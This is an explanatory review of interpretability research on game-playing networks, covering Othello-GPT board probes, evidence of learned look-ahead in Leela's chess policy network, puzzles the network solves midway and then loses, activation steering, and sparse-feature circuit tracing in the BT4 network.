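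Othello-GPT learns to predict a legal next move from a list of the moves so far, given as names of squares. It isn't given the board, the rules, or the fact that the names refer to places on a grid. There are far too many possible games for it to memorise.

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but more complex ones could recover the board. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe would output a different board, for example with one disc's colour switched. The list of moves stayed the same, but the model's predictions changed to fit the edited board. The model therefore uses its representation of the board to predict moves, which probing alone could not have shown.

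Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. When they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, linear probes could recover the board position.

The reason is algebraic. Suppose the model stores a number m for an occupied square, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose it also stores a number t, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is.

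| Player to move | Disc on the square | t | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 |
| White | White | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe for colour would need weights a, b and c that make a·m + b·t + c positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. Adding the first two rows gives 2c, so c must be positive, but adding the last two also gives 2c, so c must be negative. No such weights exist, even though m and t together determine the colour exactly. A more complex probe can read the colour by multiplying m by t.

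The new labels also made the board simpler to edit. Nanda and colleagues could change the model's behaviour by adding a suitable list of numbers to its activations, without a complex probe. The representation suits the task, since the rules for legal moves are the same for both players once we describe the board as "mine" and "theirs".

AlphaZero didn't have to learn this, because its designers always present the board from the perspective of the player about to move. McGrath and colleagues also labelled their concepts as belonging to the player or the opponent. If they had used White and Black instead, their linear probes would probably have had the same problem.

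Both studies examined the same Othello-GPT model. A person who had tried only linear probes for black and white could have wrongly reported that the model had no clear representation of the board. Probes for pawn concepts in AlphaZero and for king safety in Stockfish may have failed for a similar reason. Relabelling the discs was easy once someone had thought of it, but a superhuman program may rely on distinctions that no player has named.

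Later work suggests that the result holds for other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. All of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that needs no labelled examples, and they learned very similar features.

Othello-GPT, however, is not a strong player and was not trained to win. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so predicting them did not require it to distinguish good moves from bad ones. The experiments show how it tracks which moves are legal. To explain a superhuman program, researchers would have to find out how it chooses among the legal moves.

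The board is also unusually easy to edit, because everyone agrees on what is on each square. Chess concepts are harder to change one at a time. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen shields its king from an attack and can itself be taken. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, which changes two concepts instead of one. Editing the network's activations avoids moving any pieces, but it may create a combination of activations that never occurs in a real position. If the network's move then changes, the cause could be the concept or a malfunction in the later layers.

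## Does a chess network look ahead, and does that settle its move?

Leela's policy network chooses a move without trying any out, yet it solves many puzzles in which the point of a move only becomes clear later. A person would usually solve such a puzzle by imagining the moves that follow. The network might do something similar within its layers, or it might rely on a huge collection of rules of thumb about what good moves look like. For example, a knight fork has a recognisable shape, so a network could learn to play forks without representing the capture that comes next.

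In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues tried to find out which of these the network does. One of their puzzles begins with White sacrificing a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The paper counts each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations before the knight moves should contain information about the rook's later move to h4, and the probability it assigns to the knight move should depend on that information.

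### Finding puzzles that seem to need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move and a recorded principal variation (the best line of play for both sides) of at least three moves. To remove puzzles that simple patterns might solve, they used a much weaker Leela network with only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met these conditions:

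- The weak network gave none of the solver's moves a probability above 10%.
- The full network gave each of those moves at least 50% when it received the position in which the move was due.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply was more or less forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained after filtering. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles, not by checking which values gave the best results. The filter favours sacrifices because they are hard for the weak network to find. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, compared with 47% before filtering.

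The researchers also retrained Leela slightly so that it used only the current position. The network normally receives the seven previous positions as well, so they would otherwise have had to invent a history for every position they altered. The retrained network played as well as before.

### Patching one square at a time

For each puzzle, the researchers needed a similar position in which the winning move no longer works. A program generated a few hundred candidates by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. The researchers kept those in which the full network's probability for the original winning move fell below 10% while the weak network's output hardly changed. Of these, they used the one with the smallest change in the weak network's output. The two positions therefore differ in a detail that affects the full network but has little effect on the weak one, which has learned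 simpler patterns.

They then patched activations from the altered position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect as a drop in the log odds of the winning move, where p is its probability:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log odds make it easier to compare effects on moves that start with different probabilities. A drop of 1.88, for example, takes a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

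In the early layers, the square where the two positions differ had the largest effect, since the rest of the input is identical. In the last layers, the square where the winning move lands (g6 in the example) had the largest effect. This is also expected, because the network computes a move's probability from the activations of the squares where the move starts and ends.

At layer 10 (the layers are numbered from 0 to 14), patching the square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. The largest effect from patching any of the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

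This comparison shows that the damage depends on which square is disturbed. The effect is also unlikely to come from something obvious, such as a pawn that now attacks g6, because the change in position made little difference to the weak network. But patching doesn't show what the activations at h4 contain. They could represent the rook giving checkmate on h4, or only that the square is dangerous for Black.

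Patching the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which is also odd, since a player who imagines the whole line has to imagine Black's capture too. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much representation. They also mention that hiding Black's best reply from the network may not make White's first move look any worse.

### How information travels from the later move to the first

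If the network uses the rook move to choose the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6. Attention can carry it there. Each layer has 24 attention components, called heads, and each head computes its own weight for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares.

When the researchers patched the heads one by one, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, such as from h4 to g6. When the researchers set only this weight to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

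This is a striking result for a change to one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. The probability of the knight move depends on information that passes from one of the squares g6 and h4 to the other, so the two squares can't matter only for separate reasons. But in most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5, so the information must often take other routes or matter less.

Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. By inspecting their weights, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. A rook head connects h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 could reach, so the network could use it to work out what effect a rook would have there.

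To test this, they took puzzles whose line continues beyond the third move and cut the connections from the third move's landing square in every head of the matching type. They left the connection to the piece's starting square, so the network could still represent that the rook can go to h4, but not what would follow. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting heads for other types of piece, or cutting connections from a random square, had little effect. The researchers acknowledge that the piece heads probably have simpler uses too, so this intervention may have removed more than look-ahead.

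### A probe for the move two turns ahead

Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on L12H12. To predict where the third move will land, it gives every square y a score:

score(y) = (U · h(y)) · (V · h(t)) + c

- t is the square where the first move lands, which comes from the network's own output.
- h(y) and h(t) are the activations of the two squares, 768 numbers each.
- U and V are learned tables of weights that compress each list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant.

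The probe predicts the square with the highest score. A second probe of the same form predicts where the piece comes from. The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random parameters. The paper's summary gives 92% as the accuracy for predicting the best move two turns ahead, but its detailed description refers only to the landing square.

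The comparison with random parameters shows that the probe relies partly on what the network learned in training, but not that the network has computed the third move. A trained network represents attacks and threats, and the probe could use these to compute a forced mate easily even if the network had not.

Each experiment partly makes up for what the others lack. The probe suggests that information about the third move is present, and the interventions show that the network uses information stored at that move's landing square and passes it to the square of the first move. A collection of unrelated rules of thumb would be unlikely to produce all of these results, so the evidence for some form of look-ahead in these puzzles is strong.

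### What solved puzzles cannot show

The researchers used only puzzles that Leela had solved. This was reasonable, because in a solved puzzle they knew which line to look for, whereas a network that fails could be representing any of many wrong lines. But the restriction means their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, or what happens to look-ahead when it plays the wrong move.

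All the effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, cutting the single connection in L12H12 had less effect than cutting the other 4,095. The best-understood part of the mechanism may therefore be specialised for sacrifices and exchanges.

Jenner and colleagues say they don't have a precise description of the network's algorithm. They also followed only one line in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines, as a search would.

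### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, by Diogo Cruz, studies both questions in the same network. Cruz grouped puzzles by the squares their moves land on, numbering the squares in order of first appearance. In a 112 puzzle, such as the knight sacrifice, the first two moves land on the same square and the third on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three land on different squares.

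The grouping confirmed that L12H12 is specialized. Patching it lowered the log odds of the winning move by 0.73 in the 112 group, the largest effect of any head in any three-move group, and had less effect in the other groups. When all three moves landed on the same square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. No single head had a strong effect in the 122 and 123 groups. The importance of some heads also depended on whether the line ended in checkmate.

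For longer lines, Cruz patched the square where the fifth move lands:

| Puzzle type | Where the third, fourth and fifth moves land | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The fourth on the same square as the third, the fifth elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The fifth on the same square as the fourth | Barely visible |

The same pattern appeared for the third and seventh moves, so Cruz suggested that the network handles all three similarly. L12H12 was again one of the heads involved.

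The evidence for Cruz's claim that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead is much stronger for the third move than for the seventh. Each player's turn counts as a separate move, so the seventh move is only the solver's fourth. On 2,200 seven-move puzzles, probes became less accurate with each later move. Accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than with a random network.

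Cruz also used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines. Altering the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the first move of the other, which suggests that its activations contain information about both lines at once. But each line could raise the probability of its own first move without the network comparing their results.

### Reading a move from every layer

Unlike Jenner and colleagues or Cruz, Sandmann and colleagues looked at what the network would have played if its computation had ended earlier. They adapted a technique called the logit lens. They run the network normally up to a chosen layer and set to zero everything that later layers would add. The part of the network that normally turns the final activations into move probabilities then converts these intermediate activations instead.

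This is fairly simple in most language models because each layer adds its results to a running total. Leela also rescales the total after every step. Sandmann and colleagues therefore kept the later rescaling steps, so that the activations would be in roughly the form that the final part of the network normally receives.

They had the resulting policies play one another, with the full network and an older Leela result to fix the scale:

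| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Strength rises at every layer, but 60% of the total gain comes in the last three. Bots that played from each layer on Lichess showed a similar trend.

The network's top-ranked move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then mating with a rook on h6. At the input, the most probable move was a queen move to f2, and in the early layers it was a capture. The knight sacrifice took the lead at layer 6 with 27%, lost it to a queen check at layer 9, and dropped to second place again at layer 12, where the rook move to h6 had 52%. In the final output, the sacrifice had 88%. Across 10,000 positions from engine games,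 the ranking of moves stayed very different from the final ranking until about layer 12. The network thus seems to reorder moves late rather than steadily raise the probability of an early choice.

In normal operation, the final part of the network never receives the activations from layer 9, so a move read from them is not a choice the network made at that layer. Those activations may also be in a form that later layers can use but the final part cannot. The steady rise in strength is good evidence that the readings are meaningful. It also helps that the method has no trained parts. A common alternative trains a translator for each layer to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide any disagreement between the layers and the output.

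### Puzzles solved midway and then lost

The readings show that the network often ranks the winning move first at some layer and then outputs a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases forgotten puzzles and found them in every Leela network they examined. They filtered the Lichess collection much as Jenner and colleagues did, but looked for forgotten puzzles as well as solved ones. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, or more than one forgotten puzzle for every three solved.

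A forgotten puzzle was also included only if the full network gave more than 50% to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. The network could therefore play the rest of the line and missed only the beginning. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the line ends in checkmate, and about half of these are mates in two.

The 15 readings before the final output give the right move many chances to rank first by luck. But in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, it still ranked first after the last attention step. Only one later step changes the order of the moves, so in most cases the right move loses first place there. In that step, the network processes each square separately.

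To check whether look-ahead had failed in these puzzles, the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments and got similar results. The square where the third move lands was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and in 61.6% it had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 connections together. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, although probes on random networks were also less accurate for the forgotten puzzles.

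None of this proves that look-ahead put the winning move on top in the first place, so Sandmann and colleagues tested that directly. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had indicated look-ahead and the right move was on top at layer 13, and counted how often it lost first place after an intervention:

| Connections cut | Right move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead connection in L12H12 | 29.9% |
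| All 4,095 other connections in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other connection in L12H12 | 5.8% |

Also cutting a similar connection in another head raised the figure to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a comparable control. These figures are lower limits, because information about the third move may also reach the first move's square in other ways. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for a sizeable share of the forgotten solutions. In the rest, the right move may have ranked highest for simpler reasons, so the claim that "look-ahead operates normally" is well supported for the set as a whole but not for each puzzle.

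### The value network and the training target

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value network gives a higher probability of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy network rates highest. This comparison requires running the network again on the positions that the two moves lead to, which amounts to one step of search. The result therefore doesn't show that one part of the network had identified the correct move and another part failed to use it.

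Given only the puzzle itself, the value network doesn't see the win either:

| Average prediction | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles, before any move | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% |
| Solved puzzles, before any move | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% |

After the correct move in a forgotten puzzle, the value network's average probability of a win rises to 75.6%. The policy and value networks therefore make the same mistake about the original position. The 97.0% figure shows that this mistake is easy to discover one move later, not that the network had already discovered it.

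Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training might have taught the policy network to avoid these moves. The network learns to match the share of visits that a search gives each move, so they ran the search used in training on every forgotten puzzle. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. Training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution.

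With enough search, the full player can often correct the mistake and find the winning move. It needs more search with the final policy than with the policy read from layer 13, although the final policy guides search better on solved puzzles.

### Are "safety priors" the cause?

In the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice, but in 68.3% of cases the network prefers a quiet move to the solution. Sandmann and colleagues propose that the last layers have learned general preferences for safe play ("safety priors"), which are sensible in most positions but override the solution in these.

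To measure what each layer favours, they used concepts from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8. For every legal move m, they calculated how much it changes a concept and weighted the change by the probability that the layer gives the move:

preference = Σ p(m) · [concept after m − concept before m]

Suppose a position has only two moves that matter. A quiet move improves the player's king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn, and a sacrifice reduces it by 10. If one layer gives the quiet move 30% and the sacrifice 70%, its preference is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1. If a later layer gives them 80% and 20%, its preference is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14.

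Across 10,000 positions from engine games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that made the player's own king safer and reduced the opponent's threats. They put less weight on creating threats and exposing the enemy king. The measure describes which moves a layer favours, but not why. In the example, the preference would rise from −1 to 14 even if the later layer rated sacrifices lower for a reason unrelated to the king.

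The researchers therefore tried to change the preference directly, using a method called steering. They calculated which change to a layer's activations would most increase the network's preference for a concept, and averaged that change over thousands of ordinary positions to get a single direction. They then added or subtracted this direction on all 64 squares while the network processed a puzzle.

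Steering worked best at layer 13, when it pushed the network away from reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the steering strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half. With the setting that did best overall, the network solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. With the same setting, it also solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions helped far less.

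Several results support the researchers' interpretation. When they used the data to select the best of all the Stockfish concepts, they got a safety-related one in each of 200 random splits of the puzzles. Steering at layer 2 also worked, and about three quarters of the resulting gain still arose in the final layer. This suggests that steering weakened the late override rather than creating a better solution earlier.

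But steering against a preference can restore the right move even if that preference did not cause the network to drop it. Puzzles reward forcing play, so almost any push towards it should help. The solution begins with a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so steering did more than recover lost solutions.

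Sandmann and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They measured how well each concept separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other plausible moves. Concepts that separated them well also tended to recover more puzzles (a correlation of 0.45). But three of the four safety-related concepts recovered more puzzles than this correlation predicted, so the type of move doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. The exception was the safety of the player's own king, which helped only in the last layers and hardly exceeded the prediction. This is awkward for the researchers' account because that concept fits the name "safety" most clearly.

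They also chose to group the four concepts under that name, and they say that they have no precise account of how the network implements the preference. They have shown that the last layers shift probability away from many winning sacrifices, and that pushing the activations towards aggressive play brings most of these moves back. A reasonable interpretation is that the network does this because it represents some moves as safer, but the mechanism has not yet been identified. A stricter test would use positions where the type of move does not indicate how safe it is, such as those with a capture that carries no risk or a quiet move that exposes the king.

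The last layer improves play far more often than it spoils a solution. Without it, the policy's rating drops from 2268 to 1670 Elo.

### A real mechanism can explain the wrong move

In one forgotten puzzle, a mate in two, the network gives the winning move a probability of only 5.8%. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the look-ahead connection in L12H12, that probability falls to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore makes the winning move several times more likely, but the network still gives another move a higher probability.

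Someone who knew only that the network looks ahead would predict that it plays the mate. The look-ahead mechanism is real, and interventions change the output as expected, but the prediction fails because the explanation leaves out whatever favours the other move. Jenner and colleagues could not have run into this problem because they had removed every puzzle that Leela failed, so in their set "the network looked ahead and found the win" always matches the move.

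The same problem is harder to see in puzzles the network solves. If look-ahead and the late layers favour the same move, researchers can't tell from the move how much each contributed. Explaining the move is a much larger task than finding one mechanism that matters, because researchers would also have to measure the competing influences and work out how the last layers combine them.

Which parts of a network matter can also depend on how it is set. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network with eight layers that imitates human players. It takes a player's Elo rating as part of its input, so the same parameters can imitate a beginner or an expert. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, measured how much the score of a chosen move changed, and used these effects to calculate the average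 layer at which the heads mattered:

average layer = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for such moves by pawns, bishops and rooks. An early head kept contributing about the same amount, while some later heads contributed much more.

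The shift to deeper layers at the stronger setting doesn't show that the network looks further ahead, because the average also moved deeper for quiet moves, and by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders. Among puzzles, the shift was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one. Litman's main results come from one size of a network that imitates people, so they may not apply to Leela. But they show that a list of the most important heads can be accurate at one skill setting and misleading at another, even though every parameter is the same.

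## How much of a single chess decision can be traced?

Lin and colleagues tried to trace the whole computation from the board to the probability of a move, one position at a time, rather than following one mechanism through thousands of puzzles as the look-ahead experiments did. They studied the policy network of BT4, a larger Leela network with 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square, and ran it without search.

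In the main example, White can checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7). BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to taking a knight on g7 with a pawn (fxg7), which is also check, and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7 (Qxd7). Such failures are rare, since BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles from Lichess. A full explanation would have to show why the mate got as much as 28.8% and why it didn't get close to 100%.

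### Replacing each layer with sparse features

Each layer of BT4 has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues trained sparse replacements for both parts of every layer, 30 in total, using positions from ordinary Lichess games.

The replacement for a feed-forward part is a transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had used on language models. It receives the same input as the original part, the list x of 1,024 numbers for one square, and computes an approximate output ŷ in two steps:

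z = Top-K(W x + b)

ŷ = D z + c

- W and b turn the input into 16,384 scores, one for each feature.
- Top-K keeps the 30 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result, z, holds the features' activations.
- D contains a direction for each feature, which is a list of 1,024 numbers. The output is the sum of the 30 active directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant c.

Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ and the original part's output. It doesn't specify what the transcoder's features should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards by looking at the squares that activate each feature most strongly.

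For the attention parts, Lin and colleagues adapted a method from He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. It replaces the original heads with thousands of very simple ones, each of which can add only a single direction to a square. The activation of such a feature on square i is

z(i) = Σ A(i, j) · (w · x(j))

where the sum runs over all 64 squares j. The weights w reduce the activations of square j to one number, and A(i, j) is the attention that square i gives to square j. Again, only 30 features can be active on a square, and training minimises the squared error. Each term of the sum is one square's contribution, so researchers can see, for example, that a feature on h7 gets most of its activation from a bishop on d3.

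This is harder to see in the original heads. About a quarter of the simple units that He and colleagues found in language models were spread over several heads. *Circuit Tracing*, the 2025 work on language models that Lin and colleagues extended, replaced only the feed-forward parts.

### Building a graph for one move

To measure what a feature does, the researchers change the network's activations h at the point where the feature acts:

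new h = h + α · a · v

Here a is the feature's activation, v is its direction and α is the steering strength. Setting α to −1 subtracts exactly what the feature added. The rest of the run uses the original network, so the measured response comes from Leela itself, even where the sparse replacements are inaccurate.

They build a graph for a move m in four steps:

1. They remove each active feature in turn and record how much the probability of m changes.
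2. They keep the features with the largest effects, 200 in the case of the mate on h7.
3. They remove each of these again and record the proportional change in the activations of the later ones.
4. They connect two features if this change is more than 10%.

Finally, they interpret the features and group those with related meanings. The first four steps are measurement, but the names of the features and any explanation of why the network depends on them must be tested separately.

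### Testing the explanation of the mate

These are the interventions Lin and colleagues carried out on the position:

| Intervention | Move measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the connection from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | Qxh7 | 28.75% | 23.35% |
| Subtract the bishop features at double strength | Qxh7 | 28.75% | 0.7% |
| Copy the rook-defence feature from g7 to h7 | Qxh7 | 28.75% | 9.32% |
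| Remove the own-pawn feature at g2 | Qxh7 | 28.8% | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn itself from the board | Qxh7 | 28.8% | 91.7% |
| Subtract the queen-exchange feature on h3 at double strength | Qxh7 | 28.75% | 32.37% |
| Copy the rook-check feature from g2 to g7 | fxg7 | 35.78% | 32.58% |

The queen can mate on h7 only because the bishop on d3 protects that square. The graph contains three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information from d3 to h7. Blocking this connection in all three lowered the probability of the mate by 5.4 percentage points, so the network uses them. But if this had removed all information about the bishop's protection, the probability should have fallen almost to zero, because without the bishop White would lose the queen. Much of that information probably reaches the output by other routes.

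Lin and colleagues attribute the small effect to features in several layers carrying the same information. The three features have very similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97 (1 means identical), compared with 0.17 for random directions. They also point to the collapse to 0.7% when they doubled the steering strength.

The doubled subtraction is harder to interpret. If a feature's activation is 3, its contribution becomes 0 with α at −1, but −3 with α at −2. The researchers suppose that the extra subtraction may cancel any other features that carry the same information in the same direction. It may also produce activations that occur in no real position.

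The collapse therefore shows that the move is very sensitive to this direction, but not how much the bishop's information contributed in the normal run. This intervention also differs in kind from the first, which blocked attention instead of subtracting a direction. Subtracting vectors of the same size in random directions would show whether the move is unusually sensitive to the bishop's direction.

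The rook experiment is more convincing. Black has a rook on f7, but the knight on g7 stands between it and h7, so the rook can't recapture there. One first-layer feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.32%. Four later features on h7 lost all their activation, including one for queen attacks supported along a diagonal and one for a knight blocking a rook's protection. The activation of two others, related to checks and mates by the queen, fell by 14.8% and 31.5%.

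The explanation correctly predicted both the change in the move and the changes in between. Copying an unrelated feature of the same size to h7 would be a useful control. The result shows how the network responds when the feature is present on h7, which is slightly different from showing that the network uses the feature's absence to identify the square as undefended. Lin and colleagues report that the feature is active on only 23.8% of the squares where it should be active under their rule.

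### The pawn on g2 and "strategic complacency"

The remaining interventions concern why the mate got only 28.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2 makes BT4 choose the mate, although the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Removing a single own-pawn feature on g2 has almost the same effect, which is strong evidence that the network represents the pawn with that feature. But this adds little to the explanation of the move that one couldn't learn by taking the pawn off the board and running the network again.

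Lin and colleagues further argue that the pawn makes the network treat its queen as protected and its defence as stable, and so become less sensitive to an immediate win. They call this "strategic complacency" and say it favours a more conservative move. But the preferred move, fxg7, is hard to call conservative, because it captures a knight with check.

The researchers tested two steps of this account. Removing the pawn feature reduced a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%. This feature's activation correlates moderately (0.52) with whether the queen is protected, and the pawn on g2 does protect h3. When they subtracted the queen-exchange feature directly, at double strength, the mate gained only 3.62 percentage points, whereas the pawn feature had accounted for almost 62.

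The same intervention also raised the probability of Qxd7 by 2.03 points, whereas removing the pawn feature had reduced it from 26.1% to 0.28%. The queen-exchange feature therefore can't explain that drop.

The other step concerns a feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen. Removing the pawn feature moves this feature's activation from g2 to g7. Copying the activation to g7 on the original board lowered the probability of fxg7 from 35.78% to 32.58%, while removing the pawn feature lowered it to 1.20%. By this measure, the step reproduces about 9% of the effect. Both interventions show real influences, but together they don't establish the causal chain that Lin and colleagues claim.

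A simpler explanation may be that fxg7 and Qxd7 really are worse moves without the pawn, which protects the queen and shields the king. Black could perhaps answer fxg7 by recapturing with a rook that gives check along the g-file. The mate would then gain probability partly because the other moves had become worse.

The raw scores that the network turns into probabilities show roughly how much this matters. Each move's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Removing the pawn feature raises the score of Qxh7 from 2.04 to 3.53, while fxg7 falls from 2.26 to −0.79 and Qxd7 from 1.95 to −2.24. Changing only the score of Qxh7 would have raised its probability to about 64%, and changing only the scores of its two rivals would have raised it to about 72%.

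So the pawn feature holds back the mate to some extent and also supports the other moves. Why it does so is still unknown, and "complacency" describes the result, not the mechanism. Sandmann and colleagues' work on safe play supports the idea of complacency only indirectly, because they studied a different Leela network and most of the moves that network wrongly preferred were quiet ones.

### Checking features against the rules of chess

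All these experiments depend on the features' names being right. Chess helps because code can check many facts about a position. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, had already used facts such as "there is a knight on f3" to score sparse features in models that predict chess and Othello moves.

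Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of 21 features and compared it with the squares where the feature was active. Precision is the share of active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active. They counted a feature as active only above 10% of its maximum activation. These are some of their results:

| What the feature is said to mark | Precision | Recall |
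|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy pieces that the player's pawns can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares an enemy rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Squares a bishop can reach (layer 7) | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| Squares where the player's queen or rook can give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Squares where the enemy queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simple features match their rules well. Low recall may mean that a feature marks only a special kind of defended square that nobody has described correctly. Lin and colleagues think this is common, and it makes the feature's name incomplete rather than false. The printed rule for the rook feature mentions a knight, presumably by mistake.

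Names for tactical ideas are less reliable. One feature is said to mark mating squares, but the rule used to check this tests only whether a queen or rook can give check there. More than a third of the feature's active squares fail even this easier test.

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored the attention features, the transcoder features and the network's own neurons for consistency, without knowing which type they were looking at. Attention features averaged 3.73 out of 5, a little below the transcoder features but far above the neurons. The players saw the attention features without the squares that contributed to them, which probably made those features harder to interpret. A high score means that a feature responds to one recognisable thing, but it doesn't show what role the feature plays in a decision.

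The 21 selected features don't show how many of the 491,520 features in the 30 replacements have a clear meaning. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some features are uninterpretable and that language models can't yet label features reliably. Monroe and colleagues trained a similar model on Maia-3, the network that imitates human players, and reduced the selection problem by publishing positions for the first 20 features of every layer. They describe the features as highly interpretable, with many representing forks and pins.

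*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, goes further by using a program to search for combinations of simple game facts that match each feature. In the first layer of a model that predicts legal Othello moves, 58.1% of the transcoder features had a nearly perfect match. This result is a much better basis for a general claim, although the task is much simpler.

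### Do rival moves depend on different features?

To see whether their findings hold beyond single examples, Lin and colleagues compared the graphs for BT4's two most probable moves in many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both sets by the number in either:

overlap = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

The overlap averaged 7.05%, which corresponds to about 13 shared features out of each 100. Random sets of features would overlap by 0.17%. The overlap was 1.63% when BT4 strongly preferred one move, 8.39% when the two probabilities were close, and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

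Removing a feature also changed later features in the same move's graph much more than those in the rival move's graph. In positions with a strong preference, the average changes were 67.1% and 1.8%, respectively.

Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The figures suggest that the network computes much of the support for each move separately, but part of this separation follows from its design. A move's score comes from the squares where it starts and ends, so features on these squares must become important in the last layers. Two moves between different squares therefore tend to rely on different features, even if the network never compares plans. The higher overlap for moves that start from the same square fits this explanation.

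### What the graph leaves out

The sparse replacements don't reproduce the original parts exactly. Lin and colleagues measured their explained variance, which works like the r² score for probes. It was above 0.6 for every part and lowest for attention in the middle layers. The average size of the error was less than 30% of the average size of the output.

The features therefore miss up to 40% of the variation in some parts, and the graph omits any influence the missing variation has on the move. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces image generators in a similar way, includes the reconstruction errors in its graphs as separate items, so readers can see where the explanation is incomplete.

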